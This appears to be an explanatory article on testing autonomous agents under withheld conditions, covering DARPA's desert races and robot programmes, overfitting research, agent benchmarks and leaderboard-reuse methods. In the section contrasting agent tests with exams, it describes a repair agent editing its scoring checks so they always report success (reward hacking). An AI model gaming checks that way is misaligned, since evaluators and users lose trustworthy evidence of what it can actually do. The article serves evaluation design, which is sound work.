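# Testing autonomous agents with withheld conditions, no human help and a reward fixed in advance

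## What is a held-out, unsupervised test of an agent?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person steering it. A held-out, unsupervised test measures how well such a system works under three rules: the developers do not see the test conditions beforehand, no person may help the system once its run has begun, and the organisers set the prize or scoring rule before anyone competes. Engineers have tested driverless vehicles and robots this way, and AI researchers now apply the same rules to programs that repair software, play games or operate a computer. An early and well-documented example is the DARPA Grand Challenge, a pair of desert races for driverless vehicles that the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in 2004 and 2005.

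### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

By 2002, more than ten years of military research on driverless ground vehicles had yielded only a few slow prototypes, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. DARPA wanted vehicles that could average 15 to 20 miles per hour over rough ground, and Congress had given it the power to pay prizes for research. For the first race, on 13 March 2004, it offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to complete a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. DARPA (2006), in a report to Congress, counted 15 vehicles that attempted the route, but DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) states that 15 qualified and two of them withdrew before the start. Nobody won the prize, and the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, got a little over 7 miles, about 5 percent of the way.

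DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race on 8 October 2005. It received 195 applications, against 106 for the first race, and cut the field by watching videos, visiting 118 teams and running 43 vehicles round a speedway in California. The 23 finalists faced a new route of 132 miles. Five vehicles completed it, four of them within ten hours, and 22 of the 23 went further than the best vehicle of 2004. The two routes ran through different parts of the desert, so the comparison is rough, but the change of route hardly explains such a large improvement. Stanford University's entry, a converted Volkswagen called Stanley, finished in 6 hours and 53 minutes and won the $2 million prize.

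Each of the 2005 rules blocked a particular way of doing well without the ability that DARPA wanted to see. The agency kept the route secret until two hours before the start, when it gave every team a computer file of 2,935 map points with speed limits and corridor widths. If the teams had known the route months ahead, they could have had a person drive it, recorded the drive and built a vehicle that repeated the recording. DARPA singled out "route recording and route playback" among the techniques in the 2004 entries, so the worry was a practical one. Such a vehicle would be useless on a road nobody had driven for it, and DARPA's *Rules*, in a February 2003 draft for the first race, had described the aim as vehicles that could operate without pre-programmed routes. Two hours gave the teams enough time to edit the route file but not to drive the course, which took about six hours at the permitted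 speeds.

A team that guessed where the route ran could have scouted it, so DARPA closed the surrounding area to teams from 29 July 2005 and told them the general location only in August. It said it wanted to make sure that no participant had early access. The teams could still know what desert roads were like. One had scanned roads on nearly 3,000 miles of reconnaissance driving in the Mojave, Scientific American reported. DARPA withheld the particular route, but it told teams the size of the smallest underpass and let them practise on a 2.5-mile course with features like those of the real one.

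Under section 3.2 of the rules, vehicles had to show "fully autonomous behavior and operation at all times". This ruled out a driver on board and, more importantly, remote control by radio. The more detailed February 2003 draft required all computing to be on the vehicle and barred the team from touching it on the route. Apart from the emergency stop and some automatic servicing at checkpoints, the only signals the vehicle could receive were navigation signals such as GPS. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) reports that in the race DARPA staff started the robots, and the teams did not see them again until the finish, if the robots reached it.

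The organisers kept one means of control, a remote stop switch. DARPA staff followed each vehicle in a truck and could halt it by radio if a dangerous situation developed. The switch guarded against a runaway machine of up to 20 tons, but it could also be used to help a vehicle, for example by stopping it at the edge of a cliff. The draft rules for the first race therefore disqualified any team whose vehicle had to be stopped to prevent bad driving, but did not penalise a stop for an unrelated safety reason. That draft still put a team member in the following vehicle, within reach of the switch. DARPA's *Rules*, as revised after comments from entrants, gave the agency control of both the supervision and the stop system, so that the people with the switch had no stake in the result.

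DARPA (2004) announced on 2 August 2004, fourteen months before the second race, that $2 million would go to the team that completed the course fastest within a set time. An organiser who publishes the terms that early cannot later pick a winner on impressions or lower the standard if every team falls short. When no team finished the first race, DARPA paid nothing. Other rules did change before that race. The time limit for the prize went from six hours in the February 2003 draft to ten in the revised version. The Register (2004) reported that a flood of late entries led DARPA to change the rules again at the end of 2003 and admit only around 25 teams, which many thought favoured the well-funded ones. DARPA had reserved the right to make these changes and made them all before the start, so "fixed in advance" means, in practice, fixed by the time the test begins.

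### The basic terms

Some tests of software have the same structure, though their parts differ. DARPA (2014) also invited teams to one of these, the Cyber Grand Challenge, a "fully automated" contest in computer security. The terms below apply to both kinds of test. The software example throughout is an imaginary program that must find and repair a fault in software that the program's makers have never seen.

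An *agent* is a system that chooses a series of actions toward a goal and receives the results of those actions as it goes. Stanley was an agent because its computers read lasers, a camera, radar and GPS, and adjusted the steering, throttle and brake up to 20 times a second. The repair program is also an agent. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce more text. The model's output becomes commands to open a file, change a line, run the code, read the error message and try again. A language model that answers a single question and stops is not an agent in this sense.

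The *environment* is everything the agent acts on during the test. In the Mojave it was the course, with its gates, soft sand and tunnels, and any other vehicles on it. For the repair program it is the code repository (the files that make up the faulty software) and the computer that stores them.

The *developer* builds the agent and the *evaluator* sets and runs the test. In 2005 Stanford's team of about 50 people was a developer and DARPA was the evaluator. For the repair program, the developer might be an AI company and the evaluator a university group that has collected the faults. If one organisation plays both parts, how well the test conditions are withheld depends on how well its departments keep information from each other. The Stanford team separated the two roles on a small scale by having a testing group whose members belonged to none of the other groups.

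A test is a sample from the agent's *target distribution*, the full range of conditions in which the agent is meant to work. DARPA chose a route that it considered representative of the conditions US forces met overseas, so the target distribution was that whole range of terrain, and the 132 miles in Nevada were one sample from it. The range did not include every kind of road, and DARPA said after the race that driving safely in all environments, including city streets, remained a challenge. For the repair program, the target distribution might be all the faults that working programmers would like to hand over to it.

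*Overfitting* means scoring well on the test without performing well on the target distribution. A vehicle that replays a recorded drive is overfitted to one road. A repair program is overfitted if its developer has tuned it for months on the same hundred published faults, so that it handles those but does poorly on the next hundred. Conditions are *held-out* when the evaluator withholds them from the developer until the test is run, in order to reveal overfitting. In the 2005 races, 23 of 43 vehicles finished at least one run on the practice course, which the teams received in advance, and 5 of 23 finished the secret route. These results don't cleanly measure overfitting, because the secret route was also some fifty times as long, and length alone would have stopped many of the vehicles.

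The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and turns its output into actions, such as opening a file. For the repair program, the harness passes the model the request, runs the commands that the model writes, returns the results and may keep a file of notes. The term fits the vehicle, Stanley, less closely because Stanley had no single model at its centre. It ran about 30 software modules at once, and several of them did the work of a harness by time-stamping the sensor data, converting a planned path into steering commands and restarting crashed modules. In both cases the test measures the whole system, so a score describes the model and its harness together.

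An *intervention* is any human act during a run that changes what the agent does or lets it continue. When a faster robot caught up with a slower one in 2005, DARPA officials paused the slower one, so no robot had to overtake a moving vehicle, as Thrun and colleagues noted. The fifth finisher, a truck called TerraMax, stood in the desert overnight on DARPA's orders and took on five gallons of diesel. The organisers permitted both interventions. With a software agent, a person intervenes by answering its question partway through a run or restarting it after a crash. Work done before the start does not count as intervention, however much it helps. An "unsupervised" run is one without interventions, though people may still watch it. DARPA tracked every vehicle in real time.

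A *fixed reward* is a prize, pass mark or scoring rule that the evaluator sets before the test and does not change afterwards. It can be a prize for meeting a set threshold, like the $2 million, which a vehicle could win only by finishing in under ten hours and ahead of the others. It can also be a rule that gives every run a score. At the 2004 qualifying event, DARPA ranked vehicles by their time over a short course and deducted points for hitting obstacles, speeding or leaving the track. The repair program could earn a payment if the repaired software passes every check, or a score equal to the share of checks passed.

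In both arrangements, somebody optimises for the rule. Usually this is the developer, who reads it and builds accordingly. Thrun and colleagues wrote that the demand for speed drove many of their technical advances and made many older methods of off-road driving unsuitable. Evaluators often want this effect. In its *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) for a current medical triage contest, DARPA gives teams the scoring objectives to guide their development work, but warns that the document may still change. With learned software, the agent itself can be the optimiser. A developer may train it by running it many thousands of times and strengthening whatever raised the score, and an agent that can see its score during a run may adjust its actions to raise it.

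A *trace* is the full record of an agent's actions in one run, and of its written reasoning where available. It provides evidence of how the agent reached the outcome, which a score alone does not. One of Stanley's six computers only logged data during the race, and the team had a tool for rerunning its software on recorded data. The trace of the repair program would list every command and its result, along with any text the model produced while choosing each command.

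### How an agent test differs from a written exam

Like a school exam, a held-out, unsupervised test of an agent has withheld questions, no outside help and a marking scheme agreed beforehand. The agent test also has difficulties that an exam does not, all of which arise because an agent acts.

An agent's actions change what it faces next, so its evaluator cannot write out the full test in advance, even for private use. In an exam, by contrast, question 12 is the same whatever the candidate wrote under question 11. DARPA fixed the route and the start time, but the rest of the test depended on how each vehicle drove. On much of the 2005 route, a vehicle that left the centre of the track quickly got stuck in soft sand, so a small steering error made an easy stretch impassable. In 2004, one vehicle veered through a fence and could not get back through it. The repair program can likewise create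 a problem for itself by deleting a file that it needs ten steps later.

The risk of failure also grows with the number of steps. An exam candidate who gets one question in fifty wrong loses 2 percent of the marks, but a vehicle that failed at one turn on the 2005 route might go no further, and the route had more than fifty turns of at least 90 degrees. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets through *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. A vehicle with a 99 percent chance of making each turn would get through fifty turns about 60 percent of the time. With a 98 percent chance, it would get through about 36 percent of the time.

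Treating mistakes as independent is a simplification, because one mistake can cause others and some agents can recover from theirs. Thrun and colleagues explained that a wrong estimate of the vehicle's position could corrupt its map of the terrain, which would lead to poor driving decisions. A language model that misreads a file early may likewise spend an hour on work that depends on the misreading. But Stanley's software could restart a failed component while the vehicle was moving, and the repair program gets an error message and another try. An agent test therefore measures the ability to avoid mistakes and also the ability to notice and undo them, which an exam marked question by question mostly does not measure.

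The remaining difference is that an agent may be able to reach the machinery of the test itself, whereas a candidate in an exam hall has no access to the examiner's mark book. This matters far more for software than for vehicles. In the desert, some of the test machinery was on the vehicles, because DARPA timed them through the emergency-stop units it had given the teams to install. But Stanley's driving software controlled only the steering, throttle, brake and gears, none of which could alter the timing. The repair program works by issuing commands to a computer. If the checks that decide its score are stored on the same computer, and nothing blocks access to them, they are part of the environment, even if the evaluator didn't think of them that way. The program could then repair the fault, or it could edit the checks so that they always report success, and a scoring rule that counts only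 passed checks would give both the same score. Editing the checks is *cheating*, also called reward hacking, which means passing in a way that the rules forbid or that avoids the skill being tested.

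## Why does withholding the test conditions guard against overfitting?

Developers who know only the range from which the test conditions will come have to build an agent for that whole range, whereas knowing the exact conditions would let them build for those alone. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) develops this idea into a formal model of testing. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a numerical reward, but little in the model depends on how the agent acquired its skill.

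### A developer who wants the best score

In the model, an evaluator runs a developer's agent through independent trials and uses the scores to estimate some property of the agent, usually its average performance.

Whiteson and colleagues assume that the developer is self-interested and wants the agent with the best score, even if that agent won't work anywhere else. They thought most bias in research was unintentional, so they did not mean this as an accusation. A developer who tries fifty settings and keeps the one that scores best has fitted the agent to the test without meaning to deceive anyone. If a test withstands deliberate gaming, honest developers no longer have to worry about their own bias.

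Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a simulated car has to get up a hill, is vulnerable to overfitting because researchers already know the best way to drive it. A developer could submit a program that stores this solution and learns nothing, and it would outscore every program that learns. The score would measure what the developer already knew about the hill, just as a replayed drive in the Mojave would have measured what a team already knew about the road.

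The remedy is to test on several environments drawn from a distribution. Whiteson and colleagues define a *generalised environment* G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩, where Θ is a set of environments and μ is a probability distribution that gives the chance of drawing each one. In their setting, each environment θ in Θ is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. For a simulated helicopter that must hover in the wind, Θ could contain one environment for every wind speed, and μ would make some speeds more likely than others. An agent's expected score is then its average over the environments, weighted by their probabilities:

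E[S] = Σ μ(θ) · E[S | θ]

The developer can practise without limit, but no amount of practice reveals which θ the next trial will draw.

Suppose that Θ consists of ten driving courses, each with probability one tenth under μ, and that developers have practised on one of them. Agent A scores 95 on the known course and 40 on each of the other nine. Agent B scores 70 on all ten. A test on the known course puts A ahead by 25 points. Over all ten courses, A averages (95 + 9 × 40) / 10 = 45.5 and B averages 70. The *held-out gap*, the score on public tasks minus the score on comparable held-out tasks, is 55 points for A and zero for B. Even with only one test run, it helps to draw the course at random, because B outscores A on nine of the ten courses.

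This ranking depends on μ. If the known course made up a share *w* of the agent's intended driving, A's expected score would be 95*w* + 40(1 − *w*), which exceeds 70 once *w* is above 6/11, or about 55 percent. A vehicle that spends nine days in ten on one road should suit that road. Whiteson and colleagues use the term *fitting* for customising an agent to its target distribution at the expense of conditions outside it. Overfitting is customising the agent to the test at the expense of the target distribution. The same agent A could therefore be fitted or overfitted, depending on the driving it is meant to do.

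Averaging also gives a point on one course the same weight as a point on another. If the organisers of one course multiplied all its scores by a thousand, that course would decide the ranking. Whiteson and colleagues therefore suggest instead counting how often one agent beats the other in the same environment. B beats A on nine courses of ten. If the two agents were equally likely to win each course, B would win nine or more only about 1 percent of the time. The count doesn't depend on the size of each win, so it suits courses whose scores are on different scales.

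### Three ways to overfit

*Data overfitting* occurs when an agent fits one sample of data so closely that it fails on fresh data from the same environment. For example, a program that sorts photographs may do well on the pictures it trained on and badly on new ones. Whiteson and colleagues thought this was a small problem for agents that learn by acting, because a simulator can produce fresh data for every trial.

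Agent A shows *environment overfitting*. Its developer has customised it to the test environment, and it does poorly in other environments it was meant for. Simulators make this more likely, because a developer can try any number of designs in the same environment and learn a little more about the coming test each time.

*Uncertainty overfitting* can remain even when the evaluator draws many environments, because G is only an estimate of the target distribution. For example, the makers of a helicopter may have limited information about the winds it will fly in. If they include only steady winds in G, and a developer knows this, the helicopter may hover well in every trial but crash in the first gust.

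### How much the developer may know

Whiteson and colleagues compare three methods, which differ in what the evaluator tells the developer about G. In the *open* method, G is public, and the developer can draw any number of practice environments from it. The evaluator then draws new ones for the test. This protects against data overfitting and environment overfitting, but a developer can still exploit any difference between G and the real target distribution.

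In the *secret* method, the evaluator hides G, gives the developer a fixed set of practice environments and tests the agent on different ones. The developer has to allow for every distribution that could plausibly have produced the practice set, so the method also protects against uncertainty overfitting. The method is also practical because nobody needs to write down Θ or μ. An evaluator who cannot define "rough terrain" mathematically can still find ten examples of it.

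The *meta-generalised* method aims for the same protection without keeping the distribution secret. The evaluator publishes a distribution τ over a set Γ of generalised environments and draws one of them at the start of each round. For the helicopter, the evaluator might draw a coastal site with its own wind pattern, then run a series of flights there. The agent can learn the pattern during the round, but the developer cannot know beforehand which pattern will come up. In effect, τ represents the evaluator's uncertainty about the target distribution. Whiteson and colleagues warn that this method could take a prohibitive number of trials.

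A trusted, neutral person or group has to keep the conditions secret and run everyone's agent, because developers who ran the test themselves would see the conditions. Whiteson and colleagues considered this feasible for a one-off contest, where all the agents run at about the same time. They thought it probably infeasible for comparing agents over several years, since the conditions would have to stay hidden throughout. The open method is better for such long-term comparisons because an evaluator can draw new environments from the same G every year.

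Withholding the test conditions also changes which designs are worth building, as Whiteson and colleagues showed in a small experiment. They took three standard exercises, including Mountain Car, and made many variants whose sensor readings covered very different ranges. One learning program adjusted itself to each variant's range. Another used a fixed range wide enough for every variant, and a third, the "cheater", received the correct range in advance. The researchers tried 3,024 settings of each program on 25 variants and ran each program's best setting on 100 new ones. The self-adjusting program clearly beat the fixed one and roughly matched the cheater.

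If the test had been a single known exercise, the developer could have set the right range by hand, and the program would have gained nothing from being able to adjust it. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledged that they designed the variants to favour the self-adjusting program. Their result is therefore evidence that a test can reward adaptability, but it doesn't measure how much adaptability helps in practice.

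### DARPA's monthly tests

DARPA had already run two programmes that used a similar method of secret testing. Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR), which began in 2004, dealt with wheeled robots that drive themselves across country, and Learning Locomotion, which began in 2005, dealt with a four-legged robot that climbs over obstacles. According to *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation* (Jackel, Hackett and colleagues, 2007), research teams had previously built or adapted their own robots, which made their results extremely difficult to compare. Projects were often tested in a large demonstration at the end, and at worst the organisers chose the conditions to make success likely.

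DARPA removed the differences between machines by buying small fleets of identical robots. Each of the eight LAGR teams received two 100-kilogram vehicles, and each of the six Learning Locomotion teams received a 3-kilogram LittleDog. After three months of practice, the teams had to submit their software every month. Government staff loaded it onto an identical robot at a test site and ran the trials. DARPA thus served as the third party that the secret method requires, and teams could take part without visiting the course.

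The LAGR courses were about 100 metres long. DARPA changed them every month so that no team could memorise one, and it used sites in Virginia, New Hampshire and Texas to vary the ground and vegetation. But changing the course makes progress harder to measure, because if a robot is faster in May than in April, its software may have improved or the May course may have been easier.

To correct for differences in difficulty between courses, DARPA ran the same baseline program on every course and divided each team's speed by the baseline's. The baseline was the best navigation software of 2004, and every robot came with a copy. If it drove at 0.4 metres per second on an easy course and 0.2 on a hard one, a team that drove at 0.8 and then 0.4 would score 2 both times. Jackel, Krotkov and colleagues (2006) state in *The DARPA LAGR program* that this was a relative measure and that the programme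 had no absolute one. The ratio corrects only for difficulties that slow the team's program and the baseline alike, so a mediocre entry would get a high score on a course with a trap that catches only the baseline.

At the end of the first phase, all eight teams ran at 1.2 to 2.2 times the baseline's speed, and all passed a deliberately modest pass mark. The target for the second phase was three times the baseline's speed. When the programme ended, Yann LeCun, who led New York University's team, said in Scientific American's *No Directions Required* that the best systems were 2.5 times faster than the baseline. His figure is not an official result, but it suggests that the gains lasted through three years of changing courses.

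In the final LAGR test, DARPA placed the goal directly behind a dead end made of plastic barriers. Many of the robots could see only a short distance, so they drove in and had to feel their way out along the wall. After two runs, they had usually mapped the wall and went round it. This learning is not overfitting by the developer, because the robot learned the course itself during the test, and DARPA was paying the teams to develop that ability.

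For Learning Locomotion, DARPA made boards covered in obstacles, most of them imitating natural terrain. It used each new board in a test before giving it to the teams for practice. The boards were expensive, so DARPA did not always have a new one. When it didn't, it usually tilted an old board or changed the direction in which the robot had to cross it. A memorised sequence of steps would fail on a turned board, but a team that had practised on it would still know what kinds of obstacle it had. DARPA withheld the boards only from the developers. During a run, the software received a laser scan of the board and precise measurements of the robot's position.

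*The Stanford LittleDog* (Kolter and Ng, 2010) reports that in the later phases the teams practised on one set of boards, "A", and took the official tests on another, "B". They could make a few trial runs on the B boards beforehand, but learned only how often the robot got across and how fast. By the team's own account, Stanford's robot performed almost identically on both sets in the last phase, so its held-out gap was close to zero.

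However, the B boards contained the same classes of obstacle as the A boards, and DARPA gave the software a label for the type of terrain. Stanford wrote a small set of rules that chose the robot's gait largely from this label. The rules were very accurate in the test but would be useless on a hillside, where nothing is labelled. If the target distribution is rough ground in general, this is uncertainty overfitting, and equal scores on the A and B boards could not have revealed it. Kolter and Ng said the choice of gait needed improvement.

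The final results also support the warning about averages. The target speed was 7.2 centimetres per second. Stanford reported an average of 9.7, though the six speeds it listed average about 9.1, and its robot was below the target on three of the six boards. The University of Southern California's robot averaged 8.7 and beat the target on five of the six, according to USC Viterbi's *Teaching a RoboDog New Tricks* (2009). The article also says that some teams had "super-tuned" certain behaviours to raise their average, which made their robots slow on other boards. Although both robots were tested under withheld conditions, Stanford was ahead of Southern California by average speed but behind it by the number of boards crossed at the target speed or faster.

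### How practice changes the gap

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much varied practice an agent needs before it copes with conditions it has not met, which the DARPA programmes did not do. They used CoinRun, a simple video game that OpenAI researchers built for the purpose in 2018. A character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin at the right without touching an obstacle. A computer generates each level from a number, so there are about four billion possible levels, and the researchers could decide exactly how many an agent saw in training.

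The researchers trained one agent on 100 levels, others on larger sets of up to 16,000, and one on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for the same number of steps. They then scored each agent on its training levels and on unseen levels from the same generator. They repeated the experiment five times and ran it with a stronger neural network design. The table gives the average scores, out of 100, for some of the training sets.

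| Training levels | Basic network: training levels | Basic network: unseen levels | Gap | Stronger network: training levels | Stronger network: unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 23.19 | 97.71 | 84.84 | 12.87 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
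| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

As the training set grows from 100 to 16,000 levels, the basic network's score on training levels falls and its score on new levels rises. An evaluator who saw only the training scores would choose the agent trained on 100 levels, which performs worst on new ones. This is the same mistake as preferring Agent A to Agent B, except that here the training process, rather than a developer, tuned the agent to particular levels.

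The result also shows that agents that learn by acting avoid serious overfitting to their data only while the simulator keeps supplying new situations. The agent with an unlimited supply of levels encountered about two million, so an agent limited to 100 must have played each one roughly 20,000 times.

The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game built by Cobbe and colleagues, the stronger network, with a memory added, scored 99.19 on its 16,000 training mazes but only 87.49 on unseen ones. The gap closed at around 128,000 training mazes. With agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels, they also narrowed the gap by using standard techniques against memorisation, such as covering random patches of the picture, or by replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones. They suspected that researchers had rarely used the standard techniques on such agents because these bring no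 visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same.

CoinRun is an open test in the sense of Whiteson and colleagues, because the training and test levels come from one public generator. A gap of zero means only that the agent has mastered that generator's levels. The results also date from when researchers trained small networks from scratch on a single game. An agent built on a large language model starts with knowledge of many subjects, and its developers usually want it to handle tasks that nobody listed in advance, so new samples of a familiar task are too weak a test.

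### What to withhold from a more general agent

The wider the range of work an agent is meant to do, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the public ones. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) proposes this principle, distinguishes four levels of generality, and counts how many of 33 tests of software agents had a suitable held-out set.

| What the test is meant to cover | Example | What to withhold | Tests with a suitable held-out set |
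|---|---|---|---|
| One task in unchanging conditions | School arithmetic problems | New samples of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| One task in changing conditions | Booking a flight after the website has changed its layout | Samples from changed conditions | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one field | Using the web | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
| Tasks in several fields | Using the web and controlling a robot | Whole fields | 0 of 3 |

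Only eight of the 33 tests qualified, even though Kapoor and colleagues gave credit for just intending to create a held-out set. Seventeen had no held-out set and no sign that one was planned. The researchers often had to guess how general the evaluator meant the test to be, so the counts for each level are approximate. The survey covers tests from a few years ago, not those of 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the lack of held-out tasks matters more for agents than for plain language models. Most agent tests contain only a few hundred tasks, and a developer can program knowledge about those tasks directly into the harness. In principle, an agent that only looked up stored answers could score 100 percent on many of these tests, though real cases of overfitting are harder to spot.

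Their main case is WebArena, a test with 812 tasks on copies of six kinds of website, including a shop, a discussion forum and a map service. The leading agent at the time, STeP, completed 35.8 percent of the tasks, more than ten percentage points ahead of the next best. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in WebArena. For example, several tasks required the agent to open a forum user's profile, and STeP did this by adding a fixed ending with the user's name to the site's address, which works only until the site changes the form of its addresses.

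STeP's developers wanted to combine ready-made procedures for tasks known in advance, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that the design made sense for that aim. But because STeP was fitted to those tasks, its leaderboard score was misleading for anyone choosing an agent for general work on the web. WebArena had no held-out tasks that could have shown how STeP performed beyond the tasks it was fitted to. Kapoor and colleagues expected its score to drop drastically on unfamiliar websites, because none of its fixed procedures would apply there, but they did not test this.

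They argue that the evaluator is responsible for preventing such shortcuts, because it is much easier to design a test without them than to inspect every agent. For WebArena, that would mean collecting changes that real websites have made, building them into the test and keeping them secret.

### Agents that learn from their own runs

Some recent agents write down lessons from past tasks and consult them later. This can cause overfitting even if the developer has never seen the test and the model itself stays the same, because the notes can become too specific to the tasks that produced them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested for this in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (October 2026), using ten language models and three ways of keeping lessons: a store of notes, a written guide to a skill, and instructions in the harness.

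For each model, the researchers collected tasks that it had failed three times in a row. The agent worked through these tasks and drew lessons only from its failures. It did not find out whether it had passed or failed, or what the right answer was. After each change to its lessons, the researchers let it retry the tasks that had prompted the change. At intervals, they also froze the lessons and ran the agent on a held-out set.

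The agents fixed some of their failures but seldom improved on new tasks. Zhao and colleagues set aside about a quarter of the tasks in WebArena-Verified, a corrected edition of WebArena. The agents succeeded on 3.5 to 15.4 percent of their retries, depending on the model and the website, but most ended with a held-out score no higher than their starting score. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 25.93 to 7.41 percent on the forum tasks. On a simulated shopping site, the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 31.06 to 23.79 points out of 100. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3.5-27B, which rose from 21.64 to 32.18 points on the same site when it kept its lessons as a skill guide. Even after 800 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the gains on held-out tasks were small.

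The forum had only 27 held-out tasks, so the fall from 25.93 to 7.41 percent represents a drop from seven successes to two. Some of the repairs may have been luck, since a model with a small chance of passing a task can fail it several times and then succeed without having learned anything. The practice tasks were also harder for the model than the held-out ones, because the researchers had picked them for repeated failure. Because the two sets differed in difficulty as well as familiarity, comparing them does not isolate the held-out gap.

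A further experiment gives better evidence that the lessons were too narrow. Zhao and colleagues checked the lessons by hand, kept only the correct ones, and compared agents with and without them on the same tasks. The correct lessons modestly improved results on the original tasks in all five combinations of model, method and environment tested. In four of the five, they did not improve results on held-out tasks. The researchers found that even correct lessons remained tied to particular steps and conditions of the task they came from.

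Agents that learned from successful runs improved more on the held-out tasks. But in that version of the experiment, the practice set consisted of tasks the model had already passed three times, so the agents differed in their practice tasks as well as in whether they learned from success or failure.

Without held-out tasks, an evaluator would have seen agents learn to solve problems they had previously failed, and could easily have mistaken this for general improvement. Freezing the lessons also mattered, because an agent that keeps taking notes during the held-out tasks can use each one as practice for the next, so its later scores depend partly on what it learned during the test.

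## How does a withheld test lose its value, and how can one tell?

A withheld test guards against overfitting only as long as developers cannot fit their agents to it. That can change even if the evaluator never publishes a task. Each score reveals a little about the hidden tasks, so repeated scoring gradually weakens the protection. The tasks or their answers can also leak. A developer can also train an agent on so many imitations that the hidden tasks hardly differ from those it trained on.

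### Repeated scoring

If a test has 100 tasks and an agent has a 50 percent chance of passing each one, its expected score is 50. Luck typically moves the score by √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points, which is called the *standard error*. If a developer enters 100 equally good agents whose results vary independently, the best score will be inflated by luck. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, or about 12 points here, so the leaderboard will show roughly 62 for an agent that would score about 50 on fresh tasks.

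The table gives the expected excess of the best entry, in points, for a true pass rate of 50 percent.

| Tasks in the test | Best of 10 entries | Best of 100 entries | Best of 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7 | 12.5 | 16.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Adding tasks reduces the excess more than limiting entries does. Multiplying the number of tasks by 10 cuts the excess by two thirds, while dividing the number of entries by 100 only halves it. In practice, entries from one developer resemble each other and tend to pass the same tasks, so the excess is smaller than in the table.

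A developer who uses earlier scores to design the next entry can score much higher than by picking the luckiest one. Suppose the 100 tasks are yes-or-no questions and the developer submits 100 lists of random answers. The developer keeps the lists that scored above 50, reverses every answer in those that scored below 50, and takes a majority vote on each question. The lists now average about 54 correct answers, and the majority vote gets about 79. The developer still knows nothing about the subject and would score about 50 on new questions.

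Few developers would do this on purpose, but one who changes a harness, keeps the change if the score rises by a point and drops it otherwise is collecting the same kind of information more slowly. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) calls such reuse *adaptive* because each choice depends on earlier results. The usual statistical corrections for testing many entries do not apply, because they assume a list of entries fixed beforehand.

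Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout*, which lets an analyst check many ideas against hidden data while learning very little about it. The analyst can study a training set freely, and the evaluator keeps a second set from the same source. Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, has four steps:

1. The analyst submits a function that gives each data point a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a program classifies the point correctly and 0 if it does not.
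2. The algorithm computes the function's average on the training set and on the hidden set.
3. If the two averages are close, the analyst receives only a confirmation that they are.
4. If they are far apart, the analyst has overfitted to the training set and receives an average with carefully chosen random noise added.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one data point can affect what an algorithm releases. A second algorithm in the same paper, SparseValidate, has a simpler justification. It answers yes-or-no questions about the hidden set, such as whether a program's accuracy there is at least 80 percent. If all the answers so far fit into *b* bits, there are at most 2ᵇ possible histories of answers, and so at most 2ᵇ next moves the analyst could make. If each move has a probability β of giving a misleading result on fresh data, the chance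 that any of them does is at most 2ᵇβ. With ten bits and a β of one in a million, that is about one in a thousand. The bound doubles with each extra bit, so it helps if nearly all the answers are the expected "yes" and only the exceptions need recording.

For a hidden set of *n* points, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with *n*, as long as the analyst overfits no more than about *n*² times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a related method, treats this limit on overfitting as the main restriction.

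A contest organiser needs less than this, because a leaderboard only has to show each team's best entry. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, used that fact to design a simpler mechanism. The organiser chooses a step size, say 2 percentage points, and then handles each entry as follows:

1. Compute the entry's error rate on the hidden data.
2. If it is lower than the team's published record by more than the step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and publish it as the new record. The first entry always sets a record.
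3. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

If a team's record is an error rate of 30 percent and its next entry scores 29, the leaderboard still shows 30. An entry that scores 27.3 changes it to 28. The team never finds out whether a small change helped or hurt, so it cannot improve its score by combining many small changes that helped only by luck. Since the error rate cannot fall below zero, a step of 2 points allows about 50 new records at most, however many entries the team submits. The same counting of possible histories then limits how inaccurate the leaderboard can be.

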